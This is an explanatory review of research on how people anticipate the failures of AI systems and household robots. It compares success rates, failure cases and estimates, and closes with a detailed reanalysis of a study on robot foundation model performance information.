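# Telling users how an AI or robot fails: which information helps them anticipate errors

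## What it means to anticipate an AI's failure

People who hand tasks to an AI system or a robot have to judge beforehand whether it will succeed at each one. Researchers in human-AI and human-robot interaction study how well people make that judgement and which information improves it: a success rate, a description of a past failure, a failure the person has watched, or the system's own estimate of how well it will do. The judgement is hardest for general-purpose systems, which accept almost any request, including many that nobody has tested.

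Suppose someone asks a home robot to put a vase on a shelf. If the robot nearly always succeeds, the owner can leave the room. If it often fails, the owner might watch it closely, teach it more, or do the job by hand. If the owner knows that the robot usually fails by dropping things, they can stand ready to catch the vase. So the owner would like to know at least how likely a failure is and what it would look like.

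### Kinds of information

Information about a system's performance varies in three ways. First, it can be a task success rate, which is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, or a failure case, which describes or shows one particular way the system fails. Second, it can be observed in real trials or estimated by the system or its developers for a task not yet tried. Third, it can concern the task the user has requested or a related task that someone has judged similar. For the vase, the owner might read any of the following (the figures are invented).

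| | Rate | Failure case |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, same task | 7 of 10 attempts with this vase succeeded | The robot let the vase slip while lifting it |
| Observed, related task | 8 of 10 attempts to shelve a jug succeeded | The robot set the jug down half over the edge |
| Estimated, requested task | Estimated chance of success: 70% | The robot may knock over the glass beside the vase |

When the request is new, the first row is empty, which leaves four kinds of information. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the source of the vase example, compared these four in an experiment with home users. A record from a related task can mislead if the two tasks are less alike than they were judged to be, and an estimate can mislead if the method that produced it is poor.

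Some information is more specific than an overall error rate but more general than a single case. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) uses the term "behaviour description" for a short statement of how a system performs on a named group of cases. One of its examples is a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. Users can recognise marketing emails, so this rate shows them where the failures are.

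*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) defines a failure as behaviour that departs from the ideal, normal or correct. An error is a system state that can lead to a failure, and a fault is whatever put the system in that state. In the paper's example, poor lighting (the fault) causes an error in face recognition, and the robot then fails. Users mostly see only the failure, but knowing the fault often helps them anticipate the next one. Someone who has learned that the robot misrecognises faces in dim light can expect trouble in the next dim room.

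### Telling failures from successes

A person's mental model of a system is their set of beliefs about when it succeeds and when it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) represents the simplest version as a function, *m*: *x* → {T, F}, which marks each input *x* as one the person does or does not trust the system to solve. The error boundary separates the inputs the system handles correctly from those it gets wrong. Anticipating the system's failures means having a mental model that matches this boundary. With robots the boundary is blurry because the same request can succeed one day and fail the next, so a person does better to estimate a probability of success for each task than to make a yes-or-no prediction.

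A user can become more suspicious of an AI without getting better at predicting which tasks it will fail. For example, an AI fails 20 of 100 tasks, and two users each flag in advance the tasks they expect it to fail. The first user flags 10 tasks, and the AI fails 8 of them. The second has become suspicious of everything and flags 50 tasks, and the AI fails 10 of them.

| | First user | Second user |
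|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 8 of 20 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| False alarms among successes | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Failure rate of flagged tasks | 80% | 20% |
| Failure rate of unflagged tasks | 13% | 20% |

The second user caught slightly more failures by becoming warier, but learned nothing about which tasks were likely to fail. The tasks this user flagged fail at 20%, the failure rate of the whole set, and so do the tasks this user let through. Flagging tasks at random would therefore have worked as well on average.

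Signal detection theory measures the two separately, as sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity, or how well a person tells failures from successes, is *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of failures caught, *F* is the share of successes wrongly flagged, and *Z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The criterion, *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)], reflects how much evidence the person wants before flagging a failure. The first user, with a *d′* of about 1.7 and a *c* of about 1.1, discriminates well but flags reluctantly. Both values are zero for the second user, who doesn't distinguish failures from successes and has no bias toward or against flagging.

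Outside influences can shift a person's criterion without changing their sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people needed to say yes, but sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. Participants judged words, not the AI's reliability, so the parallel is loose, but a general warning that "this system makes mistakes" could plausibly shift a user's criterion in the same way.

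A shift in the criterion can still be useful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies the same theory to people taking advice from an AI, reports that accepting more of the advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. An owner with a precious vase may likewise be right to supervise every attempt. People can choose either policy based only on overall success rates and how bad a failure would be, without being able to predict which attempts will fail.

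The share of correct predictions is also not enough to judge how well a user anticipates failures. In the example, the first user is right about 86 tasks and the second about 50. Someone who never flags anything is right about 80 but catches no failures.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between how likely a person thinks success is and how often it happens. If the system succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which someone gives an 80% chance, and likewise at every other level, that person is well calibrated. A well-calibrated person may still be unable to anticipate failures. Someone who gave each of the 100 tasks described above an 80% chance would be perfectly calibrated but could not pick out a single failure. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point about the confidence of language models and calls the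 missing ability "discrimination". The paper also simulates the effect of lacking it, using a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time. Reducing the model's errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones.

Researchers therefore measure the two separately. For calibration, a common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts *N* judgements into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap in each bin between mean confidence and the share correct:

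ECE = Σ (|*B*| / *N*) · |conf(*B*) − acc(*B*)|

Here |*B*| is the number of judgements in bin *B*, and a score of zero is perfect. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random correct answer received more confidence than a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. With ties counted as half, the first user in the example scores 0.69 and the second 0.50.

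*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) applied both measures to people who read a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The participants' AUC was about 0.6, barely better than guessing, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same kinds of question. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now old, but this second result probably depends less on the model.

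### Why trust and reliance are different measures

Many studies of how people respond to AI failures measure trust, comfort, perceived usefulness or reliance, not calibration or discrimination. A result about one of these four does not carry over to the others.

Trust is an attitude. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) adopts a standard definition from John Lee and Katrina See, who describe trust as the belief that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the situation is uncertain and one has something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Sheidlower and colleagues, for example, asked people how much they agreed with the statement "I trust the robot to do the task on its own", and used separate statements to measure their comfort with having the robot do the task at home and the usefulness of each kind of information. Reliance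 is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or letting it do the task. Over-reliance means doing so when the system is wrong, and under-reliance means refusing to when it is right.

Scharowski and colleagues point out that trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't determine it, because workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also matter. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), for example, trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI more, partly because approaching a person had social drawbacks.

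A person's reliance on a system is an uncertain guide to what they know about it. Someone who accepts every output of a very accurate system will nearly always be right to do so, even with no idea when it fails. A person may also agree with the AI only because they reached the same answer alone. For this reason, most of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) record a person's answer both before and after the AI's advice. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite incorrect advice. This is an improvement, but it still mixes knowledge of the task with knowledge of the AI, since a doctor may reject a wrong diagnosis because she knows the disease well, even if she knows nothing about the AI.

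*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) is the most useful demonstration that these measures can give different results. Participants saw a simulated AI that judged whether plates of food were above a certain fat content and was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained itself either by showing similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. One group predicted the AI's decisions. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, but trusted the similar plates more. Another group judged the food themselves with the AI's advice, and trusted the ingredient lists more. Yet when the advice was wrong, this second group answered correctly 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists.

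Neither the trust ratings from the real task nor the scores from the prediction task would have identified the explanation that helped people most when the AI erred. The mismatch with the prediction scores is a reason not to rely on prediction accuracy alone. People with their own work to do may not pay attention to an AI the way people do when their only task is to predict it. Prediction accuracy is still the most direct measure of anticipation, but a gain in it shows only what people can foresee when asked.

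In two of the three tasks Cabrera and colleagues tested, by contrast, participants who saw behaviour descriptions alongside an AI's output were more accurate than people working without AI. The AI's output alone did not reliably produce this gain. The descriptions did not significantly change how much participants trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

### Whether a system fails, and how

Predicting that a system will fail is different from predicting how it will fail. The chance that the robot drops the vase is the chance that it fails at all, multiplied by the share of its failures that are drops. If it fails on 20% of attempts and half of those failures are drops, the chance of a drop is 10%. An owner who knows the robot's success rate can work out the first number but not the second. An owner who hears of a single drop can work out neither, because one case shows only that drops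 happen, and may well overestimate how common they are. An owner can also predict a failure but get its form wrong, for example by standing ready to catch the vase when the robot instead carries off a lamp.

People can do more about a system's failures if they know how it fails, not just how often. With only the failure rate, they can use the system, supervise it or leave it switched off. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a study in which people worked with AIs in a combat game, where the researchers had planted failures in the AIs. One AI would stop attacking and walk towards the enemy whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood a rule like this made better choices about when to switch the AI on. They could also position their own units to draw enemies out of that corner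 and prevent the failure.

Researchers have borrowed a classification of human error to describe how robots fail. The psychologist James Reason, building on earlier work by Jens Rasmussen, divided unintended errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, the plan is sound but the action goes wrong, usually through inattention and in a way others can see. A lapse is a more internal failure, typically of memory. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. Honig and Oron-Gilad use these terms for the errors of people who operate robots. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the robot, in an experiment where a robot arm had to put a plastic bottle in the trash. In the slip, the gripper stayed closed and pushed the bottle along. In the lapse, the arm moved into position and froze. In one of the mistakes, the arm smoothly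 threw away a reusable thermos.

In the vase example, each kind of failure calls for a different precaution. The owner can prepare for a slip by standing close by or putting down a cushion. For a lapse, checking on the robot after a minute may be enough, unless it has stopped with the vase in mid-air. Wording the request more exactly or clearing away similar objects helps prevent a mistake, but standing ready to catch the vase does not.

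When applied to machines, the labels describe what an onlooker sees, not a known cause. A frozen arm looks as if the robot has forgotten its plan, but a sensor fault or a software crash could just as easily be the cause. Mistakes are also easy to miss because the movement looks competent. Of the people who watched the thermos go into the trash, 42% took it for a success and presumably counted it in the robot's favour.

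## What theory predicts about success and failure information

People often lose more confidence in a system after one failure than they gain after one success. Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would also show this success-failure asymmetry, at least with a system that usually works, so it isn't necessarily a bias.

### How an ideal reasoner learns from one trial

Statisticians often use a Beta distribution to describe a belief like an owner's uncertain estimate of how often a robot succeeds at a task. An owner with a Beta(*a*, *b*) belief expects a success rate of *a*/(*a* + *b*), as if they had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. Under Bayes' rule, each new success adds 1 to *a* and each new failure adds 1 to *b*.

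| Belief before the trial | Expected success rate | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 0.50 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 5/11 = 0.45 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.10 | 2/11 = 0.18 | 1/11 = 0.09 |

If an owner starts with a Beta(9, 1) prior, a failure changes their expected success rate nine times as much as a success does. Under a Beta(1, 9) prior, a success changes it nine times as much as a failure. In general, for a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior with *n* = *a* + *b*, a failure lowers the expected rate by *a*/[*n*(*n* + 1)] and a success raises it by *b*/[*n*(*n* + 1)]. The ratio of the decrease to the increase is *a*/*b*, the owner's initial odds of success.

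If the robot really does succeed nine times in ten, the owner's expected success rate rises slightly nine times for every large drop. On average these changes cancel out, so the unequal steps don't make the owner pessimistic. But because each success raises the expected rate so little, it takes nine in a row to bring it back to 0.90 after one failure.

The larger *n* is, the more slowly the belief changes. An owner with a Beta(90, 10) belief also expects a 90% success rate, but one failure lowers that expectation only to 89%. A large drop after one failure may therefore mean only that the person had little prior experience.

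The Beta model counts every trial equally, which is too simple when some tasks are harder than others. Say a good robot succeeds at 99% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, while a bad robot succeeds at 80% and 30%. A failure on an easy task is then 20 times as likely with the bad robot, but a failure on a hard task is less than twice as likely. An ideal reasoner would therefore lose far more confidence in a robot after it failed an easy task. People can only reason this way if they know which tasks are easy for the robot, and Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge this by what is easy for humans.

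### The asymmetry principle

Psychologists have usually explained the asymmetry differently. Slovic (1993) argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which is now called the asymmetry principle. His evidence came from people who rated how 45 pieces of news about the management of a nuclear power plant would change their trust in it. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports a reanalysis of these ratings, in which bad news changed trust by an average of −4.73 and good news by +3.07 on a scale from −7 to +7.

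One proposed cause is negativity bias, the tendency to notice bad information more and give it more weight. Slovic also pointed out that bad events, such as an accident or a lie, tend to be distinct, while good ones, such as a day on which a power plant runs safely, are hard to see. Likewise, an owner will remember the vase the robot dropped but may hardly notice the forty it shelved.

### How to tell learning from bias

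Both explanations predict that failures will matter more than successes when a system mostly succeeds. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) found this in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, using a decision aid that was right 70% to 90% of the time, so their result doesn't distinguish between the explanations. Studying people with low or middling expectations would be more useful. An ideal reasoner who expects a system to fail learns more from a success, and one who expects even odds learns equally from both. Someone with a strong enough negativity bias would react more to the failure in both cases.

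To run this test, researchers have to know what people expected beforehand and how firmly. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyses an experiment that asked participants, before each task, what they would believe about an AI's accuracy after a single right or wrong answer. Someone who would drop from 90% to 82% after one wrong answer holds their belief as firmly as if it were based on about ten trials, while a drop to 60% implies only two. An ideal reasoner's answers about a success and a failure should imply the same number of trials, so a mismatch would suggest that a participant weighs the two differently. People find such questions hard, though, and the researchers could estimate the strength of the belief from these answers in only 440 of 720 cases.

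A long run of trials also helps, because experience eventually swamps any starting belief but doesn't remove a bias. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, extend the Beta model by letting a success add *w*ˢ to *a* and a failure add *w*ᶠ to *b*. With a robot of constant reliability *r*, trust then settles at

*r w*ˢ / [*r w*ˢ + (1 − *r*) *w*ᶠ]

If the weights are equal, this is *r*. If each failure counts double, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 82%, and watching for longer doesn't change it.

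Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people who each completed 100 trials with simulated drones that detected threats. The failure weight was generally larger than the success weight, even though the model accounted for each person's starting trust. This is evidence of a real bias, but the participants were rating their trust, and a person might reasonably rate their trust in a 90% reliable detector below 90 out of 100 if a missed threat could do serious harm. The model also fitted some people badly, including four who reported almost no trust throughout.

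There is also evidence for the learning explanation. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants who worked with an AI that understated its confidence adjusted their baseline trust more after its correct answers (a learning rate of 0.51) than after its errors (0.14). The usual asymmetry therefore reversed when successes were more informative.

Neither negativity bias nor the Beta model fully explains the results of studies of trust in industries. Eiser and White describe an experiment that presented the same 12 events as news about either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively. Bad news changed trust more for the nuclear industry, and good news changed it more for the pharmaceutical industry. Negativity bias alone can't explain that reversal, and the Beta model predicts the opposite, that people with low expectations learn more from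 good news. In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) also found that people with little trust in the nuclear industry judged bad news to be more informative than good news.

Eiser and White attribute this to confirmatory bias, the tendency to accept news that fits one's attitudes and explain away the rest. An ideal reasoner would also discount surprising reports to some extent, because they are more likely to be mistaken or misleading than expected ones. This effect is probably stronger for written failure cases than for failures people see themselves, because an owner who watches the robot drop a vase has less reason to doubt it than one who reads about it.

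The clearest sign of negativity bias in this literature comes from people without strong opinions. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with firm views interpreted events to fit those views, but among people with intermediate attitudes, bad news still had more effect than good news. An ideal reasoner who thought success and failure equally likely would have given good and bad news equal weight. However, someone with an intermediate attitude does not necessarily expect success half the time, and the bad events may have been more serious than the good ones.

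### What people can do with a rate and with a case

In the simple Beta model, a person holds the same expected success rate for all tasks. If the robot drops a wine glass, they lower their expectation for folding towels as much as for carrying glasses. To predict which task will fail, they need information that distinguishes one group of tasks from another.

Suppose a robot succeeds at 90% of its tasks overall but struggles with transparent objects, which are involved in a tenth of them. Over 1,000 tasks, its record looks like this:

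| | Transparent objects | Everything else | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Successes | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Success rate | 20% | 97.8% | 90% |

An owner who knows only the overall rate does best by predicting success every time. They are right 90% of the time but anticipate none of the failures. An owner who knows about the two groups predicts failure for transparent objects and success for everything else. They are right 96% of the time and anticipate 80 of the 100 failures, but also raise 20 false alarms.

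A single failure case can give an owner a hint about where the robot tends to fail. If the owner sees one of its failures at random, there is an 80% chance that it involves a transparent object. The other 20% of the time, it is a stray failure that points the owner to tasks at which the robot nearly always succeeds.

Bad news may also outweigh good news more when it concerns a single event than when it is general. In another of the nuclear studies that Eiser and White describe, participants read about either single events or standing policies. On a scale from −3 to +3, a bad event changed trust by 1.55 points and a good event by only 0.83. Policies changed it by almost the same amount whether they were bad (1.68) or good (1.69). A policy is not a success rate, but both cover many occasions, so people might react more evenly to a rate than to a single failure case.

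### Which error boundaries people can learn

The rule about transparent objects is easy to state and remember. Other systems fail in more complicated patterns, and two systems with the same success rate can be very different to work with. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) proposed that people learn an error boundary more easily if it is parsimonious (simple to describe) and non-stochastic (it separates every error from every success).

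The researchers tested this with a game set on an assembly line. Workers recruited online, 25 per condition, had to decide whether each passing object was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, and the worker could accept it or press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random so that workers couldn't learn the task and could score well only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

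With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only when Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. An owner who accepts everything from a robot that is right 90% of the time earns an average of 2 cents per task. Using the rule about transparent objects to accept everything except those tasks raises the average to 3.2 cents.

Workers learned gradually. One played with a version of Marvin that failed on all small circles. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones because her rule was too narrow, and only later realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. Other workers could form too broad a rule and distrust Marvin on every small object.

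As predicted, workers did better when Marvin's errors were simpler. They earned more when the errors followed one rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Scores also generally fell when the objects had more visible features, because workers had more possible rules to consider. But for a given number of features, scores rose as a single rule gained conditions, because the errors became more specific.

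To test the effect of randomness, the researchers varied how often Marvin erred on objects inside and outside the group that the rule described.

| Errors inside the group | Errors outside the group | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 85% or 70% | 0% | The share of workers making the best choice rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | The share stayed close to 50% |

Within the first row, more randomness still made learning harder. The payoffs may explain part of the result for errors on both sides of the boundary. When Marvin was right on only 85% of the objects outside the group, accepting its answer there earned 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when it was always right, so workers in that condition had little to gain from learning the rule. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably makes people look like better learners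 than they are. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

Failures that follow a pattern can also look random to a user. Bansal and colleagues describe one cause, "representation mismatch," in which two inputs that differ for the AI look the same to the person. For example, a robot's camera might fail whenever sunlight hits a glass at a certain angle. An owner who doesn't notice the light would see the robot carry a glass safely one day and drop the same glass the next.

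### How far to generalise from one case

Even with a simple boundary, a user has to decide which other tasks a failure case applies to. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) formally model this decision in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. Their model draws on research suggesting that people make complex decisions by recalling similar past experiences.

In the model, a person begins with a prior rule for when to let the AI answer, such as "whenever I'm likely to get this wrong myself". They then see some teaching examples. From each example *i*, they remember the case *z*ᵢ, a lesson *r*ᵢ (rely on the AI or don't) and a radius, which determines how far the lesson extends. When a new case *z* arrives, they go through these steps:

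1. They judge how similar *z* is to each remembered example, written *K*(*z*, *z*ᵢ).
2. They keep the examples that are similar enough, which means those with *K*(*z*, *z*ᵢ) > γᵢ. A lower threshold γᵢ gives the example a wider radius.
3. If any examples remain, these vote on what to do, and more similar ones count for more.
4. If none remain, the person falls back on the prior rule.

The lessons concern whether the AI or the person is more likely to be right, so they depend on the person's skill as well as the AI's. To model only how people anticipate the AI's errors, one can replace each lesson with "it will fail" or "it will succeed". The Beta model then resembles a special case in which the radius is unlimited, so every trial affects expectations about every task.

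According to this model, a failure case helps only if the user generalizes from it to the right range of tasks. Suppose the owner of the robot described above knows its 90% success rate and sees it drop a drinking glass. The table shows how well the owner would predict the outcomes of the next 1,000 tasks after drawing different conclusions from that failure. It assumes that 20 of the tasks involve drinking glasses, with which the robot fails as often as with other transparent objects, and that 300 involve smooth objects, including all the transparent ones.

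| The owner now expects failure with | Tasks flagged | Failures caught | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ignores the case) | 0 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| Drinking glasses | 20 | 16 of 100 | 91% |
| Transparent objects | 100 | 80 of 100 | 96% |
| Smooth objects | 300 | about 84 of 100 | 77% |

A radius that is too narrow wastes most of the information but does little harm. One that is too wide makes the owner's predictions worse than if they had never seen the failure. It does help the owner catch a few more failures, though, so it could still suit someone who minds breakages much more than needless supervision.

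Knowing the success rate can protect against this second mistake. If an owner flags 300 of 1,000 tasks as likely failures but knows that only about 100 will fail, they can work out that at least two thirds of the flags are false alarms. A success rate and a failure case may therefore be more useful together than either alone.

Mozannar and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much errors in the radius reduce the benefit of teaching examples. Their simulated users were more accurate than the AI but relied on it too much. With only their prior rule, these users were 16.7 percentage points less accurate than an ideal user, who relied on the AI only when it was less likely to err than the user. Thirty well-chosen examples reduced the gap to 6.4 points. With random errors added to each radius, the gap was 9.7 points, so about a third of the benefit disappeared. The simulated users were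 designed to follow the model, so these results show what the model implies but are not evidence that people think this way. In the accompanying user study, only half of the people taught with this method wrote down the right lessons.

To address this problem, the researchers showed people two contrasting cases alongside every teaching example, one just inside the limits of the lesson and one just outside them. For the dropped glass, the cases might be a clear plastic box that the robot also drops and a glazed mug that it carries safely. The model thus predicts that a failure case will help more if it comes with a similar task at which the system succeeds.

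A user can still go wrong by judging similarity on the wrong feature. The simulation avoided this problem by giving the users and the teaching method the same measure of similarity. But if a robot has trouble with transparent objects, an owner who sees it fail with a wine glass might group the glass with mugs, because people drink from both. The owner would then wrongly distrust the robot with mugs and wrongly trust it with glass shelves, whatever radius they chose.

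## The household-robot experiment on success rates and failure cases

Sheidlower and colleagues directly compared success rates and failure cases. Participants found all the information useful, but only the estimated success rate for the requested task made their predictions more accurate. The strength of this evidence about failure cases depends on the tasks the researchers chose and how they scored the predictions.

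### How the study worked

Sheidlower and colleagues studied how people without robotics training interpret published results for robot foundation models, which are general-purpose robot controllers trained on many tasks. They recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101, about three quarters of whom had little or no experience with robots.

Each participant considered 16 household tasks, such as closing an oven door or lifting the lid off a pan. The researchers took the tasks and results from published evaluations of three robot models. Seven came from *BAKU* (2024), five from *OpenVLA* (2024) and four from an evaluation of a model called the Multimodal Diffusion Transformer. With each task, participants saw a picture, a short description and a box with some, all or none of the four types of information. Across the 16 tasks, the boxes covered all 16 possible combinations. A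 full box for putting a Coke can in a basket contained the following:

| Type of information | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | 3 of 5 times, or 60% |
| Estimated failure case | Dropping the can and missing the basket, so that it falls on the counter |
| Related-task success rate | Putting an eggplant into a pot: 7 of 10 times, or 70% |
| Related-task failure case | Missing the eggplant and hitting the sink |

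Participants then rated several statements on a five-point scale, including how confident they were that the robot would succeed and whether they had enough information to judge. Next they watched a video of the robot attempting the task. The researchers chose at random whether the video showed a success or a failure, using the task's published success rate as the probability of success. After the video, participants rated how surprised they were and whether they would let the robot try again.

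### What people wanted and what they predicted

All four types of information made participants feel better informed, and success rates did so more than failure cases. The more types a box contained, the more strongly participants agreed that they had enough information to assess the robot (a correlation of 0.27).

The amount of information barely affected whether people would be comfortable having the robot do the task at home or would trust it to work alone, explaining only about 1% of the variation in their answers. The success rates themselves mattered much more. A high rate for either the requested task or a related one raised both ratings. Failure cases raised neither, but they can still be useful, because learning how a robot drops things is rarely reassuring and can make people rightly wary.

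The researchers inferred whether participants predicted success or failure from their response to the statement "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task". Agreeing or strongly agreeing counted as predicting success, and any other answer, including "neutral", counted as predicting failure. When participants saw the estimated success rate, they were right 61.9% of the time by this measure, a significant improvement. None of the other types of information improved accuracy significantly.

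| Type of information | Rated useful by | Raised comfort | Improved predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated success rate | 79% | Yes, when high | Yes |
| Estimated failure case | 63% | No | No |
| Related-task success rate | 84% | Yes, when high | No |
| Related-task failure case | 71% | No | No |

Sheidlower and colleagues had expected people to rate the estimated success rate as the most useful type, but participants rated the related-task success rate at least as highly. The researchers classed 31 of the written answers given at the end as preferring real data and 30 as preferring estimates. One participant valued real data as "tangible evidence of its reliability", while others liked that an estimate was about the task they had asked for. Eighteen people said they trusted the estimates and 11 were sceptical of them. Some used the types together, for instance by checking the estimate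 against the robot's past record. Five mentioned a cut-off, and one of them felt uneasy about any estimate below 70%.

When asked what else they would like to know, 38 people wanted more of the same kinds of information. Another 31 asked about the nature or difficulty of the task. Many asked about the robot's strength, sensors and other capabilities, and 23 wanted to know more about failure rates, possible damage or other kinds of failure. Thirteen wanted results for the requested task, and eight wanted to watch the robot try it repeatedly.

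The researchers also ran a small in-person study, in which 14 people watched a robot arm in a university lobby repeatedly try to put soup cans on a shelf. The arm usually succeeded, but sometimes it hovered over a can, pushed one into the shelf or dropped one on the table. Most participants also rated all four types of information as useful. Their ratings did not differ significantly between types, though a study of 14 people could only have detected a very large difference. Being near the robot seems to have made failure more concrete. One person worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor, and another asked whether a failure would "damage anything or anyone". The researchers didn't ask these participants for predictions, so the in-person study adds evidence about what people want to know but not about what helps them anticipate failures.

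### How predictable the outcomes were

Whether 61.9% is a good score depends on how well someone could have done with simple rules. The paper's appendix lists the success rate of every task and its related task, which is enough to work this out. The calculations below do not appear in the paper.

The 16 success rates average 66%, so someone who always predicted success would have been correct about 66% of the time. The participants were correct less often than that when shown the estimated success rate.

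| Rule for predicting failure | Tasks flagged | Failures caught | False alarms among successes | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 of 16 | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| When the task's own rate is below 50% | 4 of 16 | 51% | 11% | 76% |
| When the task's own rate is below 80% | 8 of 16 | 74% | 37% | 67% |
| When the related task's rate is below 50% | 4 of 16 | 12% | 32% | 49% |

A person using only the success rates could expect to score at most about 76%, because knowing that a robot succeeds four times in five doesn't tell them which attempts will fail. Always predicting success would score 66%, so even perfect use of the rates could add only about 10 percentage points.

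Good judgement also doesn't necessarily raise the share of correct predictions. Someone who wanted an 80% success rate before feeling confident would have predicted three quarters of the failures, yet scored almost the same as someone who predicted none. A participant imagining the robot in a kitchen might well have been careful enough to set the threshold that high. So the score of 61.9% doesn't show that people failed to understand the success rates.

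Sheidlower and colleagues suggest that participants may have been overconfident, because the robot's estimated success rate averaged only about 76% when they gave the highest confidence rating. But only one of the 16 tasks had a rate above 80%. A participant who strongly agreed on every task the robot was more likely than not to complete would have averaged 78%. "Strongly agree" also doesn't stand for any particular probability, so the 76% figure is weak evidence of poor calibration.

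### Why the related tasks misled

Predictions based on the related task's success rate would have been correct about 49% of the time, no better than a coin toss. For half of the tasks, that rate suggested the less likely outcome. The robots were more likely to fail than succeed at four tasks: stacking cups, putting a carrot on a plate, pushing down a toaster lever and putting a bottle of tea in the fridge door. The related task for each of these had a success rate of 75% or 80%. The robots succeeded between 75% and 100% of the time at four other tasks, whose related tasks had success rates of 20% or 40%.

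On average, the two success rates in a pair differed by 30 percentage points. Someone who ignored the related task and assumed the overall average of 66% every time would have been off by only 19 points. Across the 16 tasks, the correlation between a task's rate and its related task's rate was about −0.5. If a participant's confidence had followed the related-task rate exactly, their AUC would have been 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Yet more participants rated the related-task rate as useful than any other information, and a high rate made them more comfortable with the robot.

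Nineteen participants wrote that their use of the real data depended on how similar the two tasks were, and one said they would ignore the data and "just use my gut" if the tasks weren't very alike. These participants had reason to be doubtful, because the study paired wiping a cutting board, at which the robot never failed, with pushing down a toaster lever, at which it succeeded once in five attempts.

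The results partly reflect how the researchers formed the pairs. They chose every related task from the same set of 16, so close matches were scarce. In nine of the 16 pairings, the two tasks also came from different robot models, so participants took another system's record for the robot's own. Mixing models can't be the main explanation, though, because the success rates differed by an average of 27 points even when both tasks came from the same model, compared with 32 points when they didn't. A real robot with thousands of recorded tasks could offer better matches, but the calculation doesn't measure how well those would work.

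Even so, tasks that look very similar can have very different success rates. In the study, the robot succeeded 80% of the time at putting a can of soup in the fridge and 20% of the time at putting a bottle of tea in the fridge door. Both figures come from *BAKU*, which reports five trials of each task for each of two versions of the model. Adding the two versions together gives a fuller picture:

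| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Put the tea bottle in the fridge door | 1 of 10 |
| Take the tea bottle out of the fridge door | 10 of 10 |
| Take the tea bottle from a rack | 10 of 10 |
| Put a yoghurt bottle in the fridge door | 8 of 10 |
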